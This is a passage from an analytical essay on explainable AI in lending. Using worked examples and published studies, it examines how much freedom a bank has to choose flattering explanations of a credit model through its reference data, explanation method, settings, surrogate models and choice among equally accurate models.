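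People may hold algorithms to a stricter standard than humans partly for psychological reasons. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This supports the complaint about unequal standards, but it is also a reason to be wary of explanations that sound human. An applicant may think she understands the bank's model only because the explanation is worded in a familiar way.

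### When is a simplification deceptive?

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc methods against a related charge, that they give rationalisations rather than explanations. The weighted sum produced by a method such as LIME works differently from the model it explains and sometimes gives different answers. Critics infer that it probably can't provide much understanding of the model.

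Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the inference, because scientists learn a great deal from models that contain deliberate falsehoods, which philosophers call idealizations. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food using a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population.

He gives three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealization rather than a mistake, and finds all three in LIME. LIME makes the model simple enough to understand. It flags factors that make no important difference by setting them to zero. It also hides some real influences so that people can concentrate on the pattern that interests them. He thinks that for a loan applicant, this pattern is what small changes to her application would do.

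This is a good reply to the view that an explanation must copy the model to be worth having, but it helps much less in an adversarial setting, where a self-serving explanation can show the same signs. A physicist who sees the ideal gas law knows that it ignores real interactions between molecules, but an applicant who sees a zero beside her postcode may conclude that it had no effect on the decision. When an explanation concentrates on one pattern and hides others, it also matters a great deal who chose that pattern. The point about small changes also fits LIME poorly on tabular data, where its default settings make it only loosely local.

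Fleisher's defence is compatible with most of the ambiguity argument. He concedes that current methods produce conflicting explanations and that some are vulnerable to deliberate attacks. *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (Fleisher, 2023), a later talk, counts this disagreement among the methods' biggest problems. He also holds that when a bank owes an applicant the reasons for a refusal, those reasons must be true. If the bank blames her income when the decision rested on something else, it has failed to respect her right to an explanation.

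Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem and asks what separates a good idealization from a deceptive one. Her example of a bad one is a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The modellers later removed this simplification because it put too much blame on farms. It had distorted the issue people were arguing about, as a bank's explanation would if it left out the postcode in a dispute about discrimination.

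Under the theory she applies, an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She suggests several ways to test this. One is to require the explanation to give the same output as the model on every input, a fidelity of 1. She cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement. Another is to remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the model still makes the same decision.

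In the worked example, when the bank compares the applicant with a borrower who has the same income, its explanation gives income zero importance. Replacing her £30,000 with £45,000 raises her score from 30 to 70, enough for the bank to lend to her, so the explanation fails the elimination test. But if the test replaces her income with the comparison borrower's £30,000, her score doesn't change and the explanation passes. The test can distinguish between explanations only if someone other than the bank chooses the substitute value.

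Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all risk failing as idealizations. Counterfactuals have a special difficulty because people use them both to understand a decision and to find out how to reverse it. Advice on reversing a decision should leave out things the applicant can't change, such as her race. If race was the main reason a bank refused her, good advice would hide that reason. Sullivan thinks this is legitimate only if the bank makes clear that it is giving advice and not the reason for its decision.

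She also suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. This would make deliberate deception harder. In one set of experiments she cites, an attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although one designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But there is no agreed rule for combining explanations that conflict, and several at once can confuse people. She doubts the approach would be useful outside technical audits. It would also do little about selection if the bank chose the methods.

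### Pointless, harmful or only weak?

Early in the paper, Bordt and colleagues call local explanations in adversarial settings "pointless or even harmful". In the closing discussion, they make the weaker claim that these explanations are "of very limited use".

An explanation is useless as evidence if its likelihood ratio is 1. In the earlier invented example, a fair model produces a clean explanation 90% of the time and a discriminatory one 30% of the time, so the ratio is 3. The bank could instead try three methods and report a clean result if it gets one. If the results are independent, a discriminatory model yields at least one clean explanation with probability $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, and a fair model with probability $1 - 0.1^3$, or 99.9%. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and more attempts bring it closer to 1.

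In practice, explanations of the same model are unlikely to be independent. If postcode dominates the scores, most reasonable methods may show it, and extra attempts will gain the bank little. If all three methods always agree, the ratio stays at 3. The ambiguity argument shows why selection weakens the evidence, but it doesn't by itself prove that the evidence is worthless.

Whether the explanation is harmful also depends on the recipient. An examiner who starts at even odds and knows that the bank had three attempts at an explanation should end up 60% confident that the model is fair. She loses nothing by looking at it. An applicant who takes the explanation at face value will be 75% confident, and may drop a good complaint. Bordt and colleagues worry that people will wrongly come to believe a decision was justified or objective in this way. The worry is reasonable, since Sullivan cites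 research in which LIME could be used to manipulate users' trust, but how often this happens to loan applicants is an empirical question.

Even truthful explanations can cause harm. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative. He favours an account of manipulation based on indifference rather than on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A natural example would be a bank that chose its explanations only to stop complaints, without caring whether they helped applicants understand the decision.

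Explanations can also do harm by replacing something better. Bordt and colleagues cite a warning that a right to explanation could become a box-ticking exercise that looks like compliance but gives the applicant nothing of value. If a regulator accepts SHAP charts instead of testing the model for discrimination, the applicant is worse off than without them. Bordt and colleagues argue separately that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly.

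The paper's premises best support its phrase "very limited use". The applicant can still use a true counterfactual to plan her next application, and an explanation that shows no sign of discrimination may still be weak evidence of fairness. How weak depends largely on how much the bank can change an explanation without saying anything false.

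## How much can an explanation change while the model stays the same?

Suppose the bank has finished training its model, so every applicant's score is fixed. It can still change the explanations a great deal through its choice of reference data, explanation method, the method's settings, and any surrogate it publishes. Retraining would give it even more options, since *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that 76.8% of pairs of models that made the same prediction differed on at least one of their three most important features.

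### Reference data

The effect of reference data is easiest to see in a model you can work out by hand. Suppose the bank uses

$$\text{score} = 0.02 \times \text{income} + 0.05 \times \text{years at address}$$

with income in thousands of pounds. An applicant earns £30,000 and has lived at her address for two years, so she scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. The model has no interactions between features, so SHAP gives the same answer whatever order you add them in. Each feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between her value and the average in the reference data.

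| Reference data | Average income | Average years at address | Attribution to income | Attribution to years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £50,000 | 4 | 0.02 × (30 − 50) = −0.40 | 0.05 × (2 − 4) = −0.10 |
| Applicants from her district | £31,000 | 10 | 0.02 × (30 − 31) = −0.02 | 0.05 × (2 − 10) = −0.40 |

Both rows are exact. The attributions add up to −0.50 in the first row and −0.42 in the second, which are the differences between her score and the average scores of the two groups (1.20 and 1.12). She will think the bank refused her because of her low income if it sends her the first row, or because she moved house recently if it sends the second. The bank could defend either choice, since comparing her with all applicants is the obvious default and a branch manager might reasonably ask why she scored lower than her neighbours.

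The bank can move most of the blame from one feature to another even if the model only adds up separate penalties and so has no combined effect to divide between features. It could even reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. If it compares the applicant with a group that earns £25,000 on average, her income gets +0.10, as if it had helped her.

Comparing her with her own district would also hide any penalty the score included for living there. Everyone in the reference data would have the same penalty, so her postcode's attribution would be exactly zero, however large the penalty was. In the same way, sex gets an attribution of zero if the bank compares women only with other women. That zero is no evidence about whether the model directly penalises women (its likelihood ratio is 1), because it would appear either way.

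Bordt and colleagues built a toy example with two groups, which you can think of as men and women applying for credit. They used SHAP to explain the same prediction twice, first with one group as the reference data and then with the whole dataset. The attribution moved almost completely from one feature to the other.

### Explanation methods

Different methods also rank the features of the same two-feature model differently. Some methods report the gradient, which is how much the score changes when a feature rises by one unit. The gradient is 0.02 for income and 0.05 for years at address, so years at address comes first. Gradient times Input multiplies each gradient by the applicant's own value, which gives 0.60 for income and 0.10 for years at address, so income comes first. The gradient also depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands of pounds, the gradient for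 income would be 0.20, and income would come first under both methods.

Real models behave similarly. Bordt and colleagues trained a gradient boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on the Adult census data. The model used 12 features to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and it was right 87% of the time. They then explained its prediction for one person using LIME, two versions of SHAP, and attributions derived from DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. One version of SHAP gave the person's age a large share of the attribution, while DiCE gave the largest share to capital gains.

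This example covers one person, whom they picked from the first six in their test data. They also compared LIME with SHAP on newer census data, and report that two methods can give very similar or completely different attributions, depending on the person. The example therefore shows that large differences occur, but we can't tell from it how often.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, tried to measure how much explanations of the same model differ. They first asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement between two explanations. All but one said you can't directly compare the numbers from different explanation methods. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against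 it in another.

The researchers turned these answers into six measures, each of which is lower when two explanations disagree more. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that appear in both top-$k$ lists:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of the $k$ most important features in the two explanations. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The other two measures compare whole rankings. Rank correlation is the usual Spearman coefficient, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

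The measures can give very different scores for the same change. Suppose one explanation ranks the top five features as postcode, income, debts, missed payments and age, and a second moves postcode to fifth place and keeps the others in the same order. Feature agreement is 1, because both lists contain the same five features. Pairwise rank agreement is 0.6, and rank agreement and rank correlation are both 0. This change would help a bank that wanted to play down postcode, but feature agreement would not show it.

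Krishna and colleagues ran six explanation methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients) on models for four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables about people. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For methods that rely on random sampling, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Sampling noise therefore probably explains little of the disagreement between methods.

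On the neural network for COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but this means little because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, and disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, a much simpler model. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

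These results don't directly show how much freedom the bank has to choose its explanation. Gradient methods don't work on tree-based models, so a bank with such a model could use only LIME and Kernel SHAP from this list. The measures also combine all the features they compare, while a bank with something to hide cares about one or two. Low rank agreement could come from differences in the order of features that nobody would contest.

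*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that most reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities. This is clearly true in the two-feature model, where the gradient and Gradient times Input are both correct. But the bank only needs several respectable methods that rank the features differently, even if none of them is wrong.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between attributions to how each method fills in absent features and how it treats interactions between features, then searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree anyway. If a bank is explaining a decision to an applicant who falls in such a region, it gains little by switching between those methods.

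### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 practitioners and researchers five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions, selected because they conflicted, and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient times Input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. One participant noticed that Gradient times Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate bias in the data.

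Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The paper's finding that 86% of practitioners use ad hoc heuristics or are unsure what to do is based on twelve of these fourteen people. It is still useful evidence about examiners, who would need an accepted standard before they could call the bank's choice of method improper.

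A measure of which explanation best matches the model might provide that standard, but researchers have proposed many such measures. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that having so many leaves users unsure how to proceed. A bank could choose the measure that favours its preferred explanation method.

### LIME's settings

If the bank uses LIME, it still has to choose the bandwidth and the number of made-up applicants. Halving the bandwidth raises every weight to the fourth power, so a made-up applicant with half the weight of an exact match would then have a sixteenth of it.

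To see what this does to an explanation, go back to the model with two incomes and two payment records. The applicant scores 30. She would have scored 70 with the higher income, 60 with a clean payment record, and 80 with both. Let $w$ be the weight of a made-up applicant who differs from her on one feature, so that someone who differs on both has weight $w^2$. With unlimited made-up applicants, spread evenly over the four possibilities, and no penalty for length, LIME's coefficients are

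$$\text{income} = \frac{-40 - 20w}{1 + w}, \qquad \text{missed payment} = \frac{-30 - 10w}{1 + w}$$

Low income lowers the score by 40 points for people who have missed a payment and by 20 points for people who haven't. LIME averages these two figures, and the bandwidth sets how much weight the second one gets. The coefficients range from −40 and −30 with a very narrow bandwidth ($w$ close to 0) to −30 and −20, the same as the SHAP values, with a very wide one ($w$ close to 1). The default gives about −32 and −22.

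The bank can change income's coefficient by a third, but income stays 10 points ahead of the missed payment at every bandwidth. With three or more features, the bandwidth can also change which feature comes first. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have proposed principled ways to set the bandwidth, which would reduce the bank's freedom if everyone adopted one of them.

LIME draws its made-up applicants at random, so two runs can give different explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, note that a provider could repeat the run until it gets an explanation it likes. Suppose, with invented figures, that postcode's coefficient averages −3 points across runs, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the variation follows a bell curve, the most flattering of 20 runs will give about −1.1. The standard deviation shrinks with the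 square root of the number of made-up applicants, so with a hundred times as many, it falls to 0.1 and the most flattering of 20 runs gives about −2.8. An examiner can therefore remove most of this freedom by requiring a large sample.

### Counterfactuals

Counterfactuals give the bank many more explanations to choose from. On the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual under a common type of black-box model.

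*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists several accepted standards for a good counterfactual. It should be close to the real case, resemble a realistic person, and change few features. These standards can conflict, because changing only one feature may produce someone who could hardly exist, while a realistic person may differ from the applicant in many features.

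Goethals and colleagues show how much an explanation can depend on the choice of algorithm, using one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset with 14 features. The SEDC algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account. DiCE changed only the entry for other investments, from 0 to 24. Four versions of a third algorithm, NICE, changed between four and eight features, including time in the current job and savings.

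Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. For this applicant, that conclusion depends heavily on the WIT algorithm, which changed all 14 features at once. It is the only algorithm in the table that changed the applicant's sex, but it also changed the applicant's age from 16 to 278 in the dataset's coding. Few banks could credibly give that explanation. Keeping a feature out is much easier, since a provider could leave out sex by choosing any other algorithm in the table. Goethals and colleagues also cite wider tests that found it feasible both to include and to exclude specific features.

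DiCE lets the user list the features that a counterfactual may change. This is useful because an applicant can't act on a counterfactual that requires being younger. But if sex is not on the list, no counterfactual will show that it mattered, so its absence from the explanation is not evidence that the model ignored it. The applicant would need to see the list to know this.

Wachter and colleagues suggested that several varied counterfactuals may help people more than the single closest one. This is probably true for someone planning her next application, even if the bank chooses the counterfactuals, because she can pick the easiest change. Variety helps much less with a complaint about discrimination, because a bank with a hundred counterfactuals to choose from can send five very different ones that all leave out the feature in dispute.

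### What fidelity leaves open

A bank might publish a small decision tree and report that it matches the bank's model on 95% of applicants. If the tree approves men and women at the same rate, how much could the model's approval rates for men and women differ?

Let $F$ be the fidelity, and let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the shares of groups A and B on which the surrogate and the model disagree. Each disagreement changes one person's decision, so the surrogate's approval rate for group A can differ from the model's by at most $d_A$, and for group B by at most $d_B$. The gap between the two groups can therefore differ by at most $d_A + d_B$. If the groups make up shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of all applicants, the overall rate of disagreement is $p_A d_A + p_B d_B = 1 - F$, and so

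$$|\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}} - \text{gap}_{\text{model}}| \;\le\; d_A + d_B \;\le\; \frac{1-F}{\min(p_A, p_B)}$$

With two equal groups and 95% fidelity, the surrogate's gap in approval rates can differ from the model's by up to 0.05/0.5, or 10 percentage points. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the model approves 300 men and 250 women, a gap of 10 points. A surrogate could make the same decisions but also approve 50 of the women the model refused. It would then approve 300 men and 300 women, so its gap would be zero, and its fidelity would be 950/1,000, or 95%.

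A surrogate can misstate the approval rate of a small group by much more. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants, the limit at 95% fidelity is 50 percentage points. For example, the model could approve 60% of the majority and 10% of the minority while the surrogate approves 60% of both.

The bound also works as a guarantee. If someone independent has verified the 95% fidelity and the groups are equal in size, the model's gap can't exceed the surrogate's by more than 10 points. If the surrogate's gap is 3 points, for example, the model's is at most 13. This holds even if the bank tried a thousand surrogates and published the one with the smallest gap. At 99% fidelity, the limit falls from 10 points to 2. A regulator worried about a small minority could ask for the fidelity within each group, since 99% in both groups limits the difference between the model's gap and the surrogate's to 2 points,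 whatever the groups' sizes.

The guarantee applies only if the fidelity holds for the people whose approval rates are in question, and estimating fidelity from a small sample adds error. The guarantee also covers only approval rates, so a surrogate can still use income when the model uses postcode. An examiner who has the model's decisions and knows each person's group can calculate the gap directly, so the bound is most useful when whoever verified the fidelity didn't know people's groups.

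Experiments suggest that a surrogate can appear much fairer than the model it explains while still matching most of its predictions. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) searched for such surrogates using four measures of unfairness, including the approval gap. For every measure and type of black box they tested, they found surrogates with less than half of the model's unfairness. Fidelity stayed above 92% on the Adult data, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on COMPAS.

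The Adult result is the most worrying of these. Its models had gaps of 16 or 17 points between men and women, and if the groups were the same size, a surrogate with 92% fidelity could completely hide a 16-point gap. The credit card result is weaker evidence because those models had gaps of only 2 or 3 points. Aïvodji and colleagues also found that fidelity was about as high for people whose data they had not used to build the surrogate, so an examiner who tests the surrogate on new applicants may not notice anything wrong.

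In all these cases, a provider who honestly reports the reference data, settings and fidelity has said nothing false. But researchers have shown that providers can deliberately falsify most kinds of explanation.

### Why a provider would choose one explanation over another

So far the bank has wanted to avoid a complaint. Goethals and colleagues describe several other motives, which they group under three aims.

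| Aim | Motive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate liability | Fairwashing, or making an unfair model look fair | A bank that favours one group tells a refused applicant that twice the income would have been enough |
| Mitigate liability | Avoiding blame | A maker of self-driving cars attributes an accident to human error |
| Implement beliefs | Propaganda | A group that wants stricter rules for immigrants highlights the role of language skills in a model of integration and plays down government support |
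| Implement beliefs | Avoiding unwanted applicants | An employer gives older candidates advice that they can't act on |
| Increase profit | Advertising | A rejected candidate learns that knowing Python would have got him an interview, next to an advert for a Python course |
| Increase profit | Steering people to profitable actions | A hospital prefers explanations that favour expensive treatments |
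| Increase profit | Keeping users engaged | A platform gives each user the explanation that suits his or her existing views |

These scenarios are imagined, and the paper doesn't report any provider doing these things. They matter for the argument because providers with different interests would prefer different explanations. A lender worried about a lawsuit wants to leave out anything that looks like discrimination. A lender that earns money from adverts wants whichever counterfactual sells something, which might still be good advice. Interests can also differ within an industry, since an insurer may prefer explanations that favour the cheaper treatment.

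The employer who avoids older candidates is especially hard for an examiner to catch. The model may treat everyone alike, and every explanation may be true, while younger candidates hear about changes they could make in a week and older ones hear about changes they could never make. An examiner who tests the model for discrimination, or checks the explanations one at a time, will find nothing wrong. She would have to collect explanations from many candidates and compare how easy the advice is to follow in each group.

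Goethals and colleagues mention a kinder motive, avoiding explanations that would reinforce a stereotype, but they question whether an unregulated company should make that decision. They also expect a provider that switches methods between recipients to attract attention, because a bar chart of attributions looks nothing like a counterfactual. Changing the settings leaves the format the same, so two refused applicants who compared letters would have little reason to suspect it. As a short-term measure, Goethals and colleagues want regulators to make providers disclose the method and settings they used, which would make it harder to change them from one applicant to the next.

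## How much can a provider gain by choosing among equally accurate models?

A bank that discloses its explanation method and settings still chooses the model. Its analysts probably trained dozens, and several may have predicted repayment about equally well while relying on different factors. The bank can pick the model whose explanations it likes and then explain it with a standard method at the default settings.

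### The Rashomon set

Long before LIME and SHAP existed, statisticians knew that different models can be equally accurate. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures in statistics. Statisticians in the first assume that a particular kind of random process generated the data and try to work out its details, while those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for an algorithm that predicts well. According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, one of Breiman's key arguments against the first culture was that many different models are often equally good, so nobody can tell which of them generated the data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four accounts of the same crime conflict.

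The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a given class whose error is within a stated tolerance of the best one. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, write it as

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \epsilon, S) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}_S(h) \le \hat{L}_S(h_S) + \epsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models, $S$ is the data, $\hat{L}_S(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on that data, $h_S$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The set depends on all of these, so a bank can enlarge it by considering more kinds of model or by putting up with slightly more error.

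There is a limit to how much the decisions of models in the set can differ. If two models disagree about whether someone will repay, one of them must be wrong. They therefore can't disagree about more people than they get wrong between them. The best model is wrong about a share $\hat{L}_S(h_S)$ of people and any other model in the set about at most $\epsilon$ more, so the best model and any other can disagree on at most a share

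$$2\hat{L}_S(h_S) + \epsilon$$

of the applicants. If the best model is wrong about 10% of them and the tolerance is tiny, another model could make a different decision for up to 20%. If the best model is wrong about 25%, the limit is 50%. A bank therefore has more room to choose when repayment is hard to predict.

This limit applies only to decisions. Two models can make the same decision about every applicant and still have completely different explanations.

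### Correlated features

Suppose the bank's model uses only two features, the applicant's income ($x_1$) and the average income in her postcode ($x_2$). The bank standardizes both, recording each as the number of standard deviations above or below the average applicant. Richer people tend to live in richer areas, so the two features have a correlation $\rho$, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if either could be calculated exactly from the other.

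Suppose also that how well people repay is the average of the two features plus random noise with a variance of 1. The bank considers models of the form

$$a x_1 + (1-a) x_2$$

where $a$ is the weight on the applicant's own income. No model can predict the noise, so every model has a mean squared error of at least 1. Any further error comes from the difference between the model and the true average, which is $(a - \tfrac12)(x_1 - x_2)$. The variance of $x_1 - x_2$ is $2(1-\rho)$, so

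$$\text{excess error} = (a - \tfrac12)^2 \cdot 2(1-\rho)$$

The best model has $a = \tfrac12$. If the bank accepts an excess error of up to 0.025 and the correlation is 0.95, $(a-\tfrac12)^2$ can be as large as 0.025/0.1 = 0.25, so $a$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The Rashomon set then includes a model that ignores the postcode and another that ignores the applicant's own income. The best model explains 49% of the variation in repayment, and these two each explain 48%. If the correlation is 0.5, with the same tolerance, $a$ has to be between 0.34 and 0.66, so every model in the set gives substantial weight to both features.

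The two features have a correlation of 0.95, and the example applicant is one standard deviation below average on both. SHAP compares her with the average applicant.

| Model | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to postcode | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only ($a=1$) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Most accurate ($a=\tfrac12$) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Postcode only ($a=0$) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.025 |

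Her score is the same whichever model the bank uses, but the bank's choice of model determines whether an accurate explanation attributes all, half or none of it to her postcode.

The choice of model does matter to someone with an average income who lives in a poor area. If her postcode is one standard deviation below average, she scores 0 under the income-only model and −1 under the postcode-only model. But such people are rare when the features are highly correlated. If both features follow a bell curve, they differ by at least one standard deviation for fewer than 1 applicant in 600 at a correlation of 0.95, compared with nearly a third of applicants at 0.5. Because the data contain few people on whom the models differ much, they provide little evidence about which model is right.

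With an even higher correlation, the bank can reverse the sign of an attribution. At 0.99, $a$ can be as high as 1.62, which gives the postcode a weight of −0.62. The bank could then tell the applicant that living in a poor area had raised her score. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel call two explanations contradicting if a feature counts for someone under one good model and against them under another. They prove for a common type of linear model that the possible range of a coefficient widens as its feature becomes more correlated with another. Among uncorrelated features, they find that those that vary little and have a coefficient near zero are the most likely to change sign.

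The attributions in the table use Kernel SHAP's rule for absent features. The bank would have much less freedom under the original definition of SHAP, which gives absent features values typical of people who share the known features. The applicant's postcode would then get part of the credit even under a model that never reads it, as lifting did in the removals firm's model. The postcode's attribution would be −0.475 under the income-only model and −0.525 under the postcode-only model. A regulator who required this rule would stop the bank from gaining much by switching models, but she couldn't use the explanation to tell whether the model reads the postcode.

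### Limited data

So far the tolerance has been an arbitrary number. One way to choose it is to count two models as equally good if the bank can't tell from its data which is better. With less data, more models count as equally good.

In the two-feature example, suppose a model's true error exceeds the best model's by $\epsilon$, and the bank measures the difference on $n$ test applicants. The measured difference has a standard error of about $2\sqrt{\epsilon/n}$, mostly because of the noise in repayment. If the bank requires a difference of at least two standard errors before calling one model worse, it can detect the excess error only if $\epsilon$ is at least $16/n$.

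| Test applicants | Smallest excess error the bank can detect | Range of $a$ at a correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.025 | 0 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000016 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

A bank with 640 test applicants can truthfully say it doesn't know whether the income-only model is less accurate, while a bank with a million would know that it is. More data doesn't remove the larger bank's freedom to choose that model, because it can still argue that the loss of accuracy is too small to matter. But an examiner could then ask what the bank gained in return.

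Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, tested whether explanations of good models become more similar as the data grow. On each of five datasets, they compared 17 types of model, kept the best three, trained them on samples of different sizes, and explained them with SHAP. With fewer than 128 records, the explanations varied widely. On three of the datasets, they became more similar as the sample grew, with correlations between sample size and similarity of 0.77 to 0.88. The student dataset showed no such trend because the explanations were similar from the start. The trend was unclear on German Credit, where the models barely predicted better than chance.

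This is encouraging for banks with a lot of data, but probably less so than the correlations suggest. Poiret and colleagues defined the consensus as the average explanation from models trained on the largest sample, so explanations from larger samples were bound to come closer to it. They also ignored whether a feature counted for or against someone, so their measure would miss explanations that contradicted each other on this. And they compared only three models per dataset, all chosen for accuracy. A bank that searched for an unusual explanation might find one well outside the range of those three.

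### How much explanations differ between real models

Bordt and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a patient's diabetes would progress more than the median over a year. Linear regression was right 71% of the time and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 74%. With error rates of 29% and 26%, the models could have disagreed on up to 55% of the patients, but they disagreed on only 6%. Even so, when both models made the same prediction for a patient, SHAP could give quite different explanations for it.

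They also tested counterfactuals on the German Credit data, using a boosted tree with 76% accuracy and a logistic regression with 74%. For a typical person who got the same decision from both models, they generated a varied set of counterfactuals from the boosted tree. Fewer than half of these would also have changed the logistic regression's decision. This affects applicants even if the bank doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose a woman spends a year following the bank's advice, and the bank meanwhile replaces its model with an equally accurate one. Going by this experiment, the bank would more likely than not refuse her again, although this is only one experiment with one typical person.

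The choice of model can also determine whether changing one feature can reverse a decision. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, Bordt and colleagues found many single-feature counterfactuals for linear regression but none for a random forest with a similarly low error. A lender with two such models could choose the one for which no single change would get an applicant her loan.

An explanation doesn't show whether a model is accurate, either. On the same breast cancer data, one classifier was right 96% of the time and another, trained on random labels, was right 36% of the time, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. An examiner therefore has to check a model's accuracy separately before accepting that it belongs to the Rashomon set.

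The models in these experiments were of different kinds, but Brunet and colleagues show that explanations can also differ between models of the same kind. They trained 200 neural networks on an artificial dataset with two features, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random steps in its training. They kept the best six, whose accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 93.6%. At some points these networks made nearly the same prediction, but their gradients pointed in very different directions, so explanations based on those gradients would have differed about which feature mattered. An examiner would find it hard to object to a bank's choice of random seed, since no seed is more correct than another.

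Brunet and colleagues found that disagreement among models about an applicant's prediction is a poor guide to how stable her explanation is. An explanation depends on how the model's score changes near the applicant as well as on the score itself, and the two can vary separately. The distance to the nearest approval can also vary separately, so a counterfactual can stop working when the attributions have hardly changed. A bank therefore can't reassure an examiner about its explanations by showing that all its equally accurate models refused the applicant.

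They also tested Shapley values on three risk-assessment datasets, in areas such as credit and insurance, and report that the explanations were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. One response is to report the range of attributions across the whole Rashomon set instead of one model's attributions.

A provider doesn't have to rely on luck, because automated model search can find accurate models with an explanation it prefers.

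### How much outcomes differ

Models in the Rashomon set can also treat groups of people very differently. Langlade and colleagues measured this difference using records of credit card customers in Taiwan and models that predicted who would miss a payment. For each kind of model, they used an exact search to find the good models most and least favourable to women.

They studied two kinds of simple model. A scoring system adds up whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, but its branches can rejoin. They set the tolerance as a percentage of the difference in error between the best model and a rule that always gives the more common answer. The table shows the percentage of women a model predicted would default minus the percentage of men, so positive numbers are worse for women.

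| Kind of model | Range at 1% tolerance | Range at 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, up to 15 non-zero coefficients | −6 to +16 points | −14 to +24 points |
| Scoring system, up to 9 non-zero coefficients | no such model | −5 to +18 points |
| Decision diagram, up to 7 branching points | −19 to +28 points | −24 to +33 points |
| Decision diagram, up to 4 branching points | −18 to +27 points | −22 to +31 points |

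These are wide ranges for models of almost equal accuracy. The researchers trained each model on 500 people, and a model within the 1% tolerance could make at most two more mistakes than the best model. But they measured the ranges on the same 500 people, and a search this thorough can find models that fit quirks of a small sample, so the range for new applicants might be narrower. The figures are averages over five samples, and the ends of the ranges had standard deviations of 5 to 14 points.

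One such model from the 20% set is a scoring system that gives 5 points for being late with each of two recent payments and smaller amounts for four other facts, including 2 points for being a woman. It predicts a default if the total is more than 10. A man who was late with both payments and has no other points gets 10, so the model predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record gets 12, so it predicts that she will default. Anyone who reads the model can see this penalty, but it could go unnoticed in a black box.

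Simpler models gave the provider less freedom, which supports the view that a bank with a readable model has less room to choose its explanations. However, limiting the models to at most 9 coefficients, with a tolerance of 10%, left an average range of 1 to 12 points, all of it worse for women. Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination against women is then "certifiably inevitable", but this is too strong. The more favourable end of the range had a standard deviation of 11 points across the samples, so some samples probably had a model that treated women at least as well as men. Decision diagrams trained on the same samples could also favour either sex. If a bank claims that no fairer model is available, an examiner should ask which kinds of model it considered.

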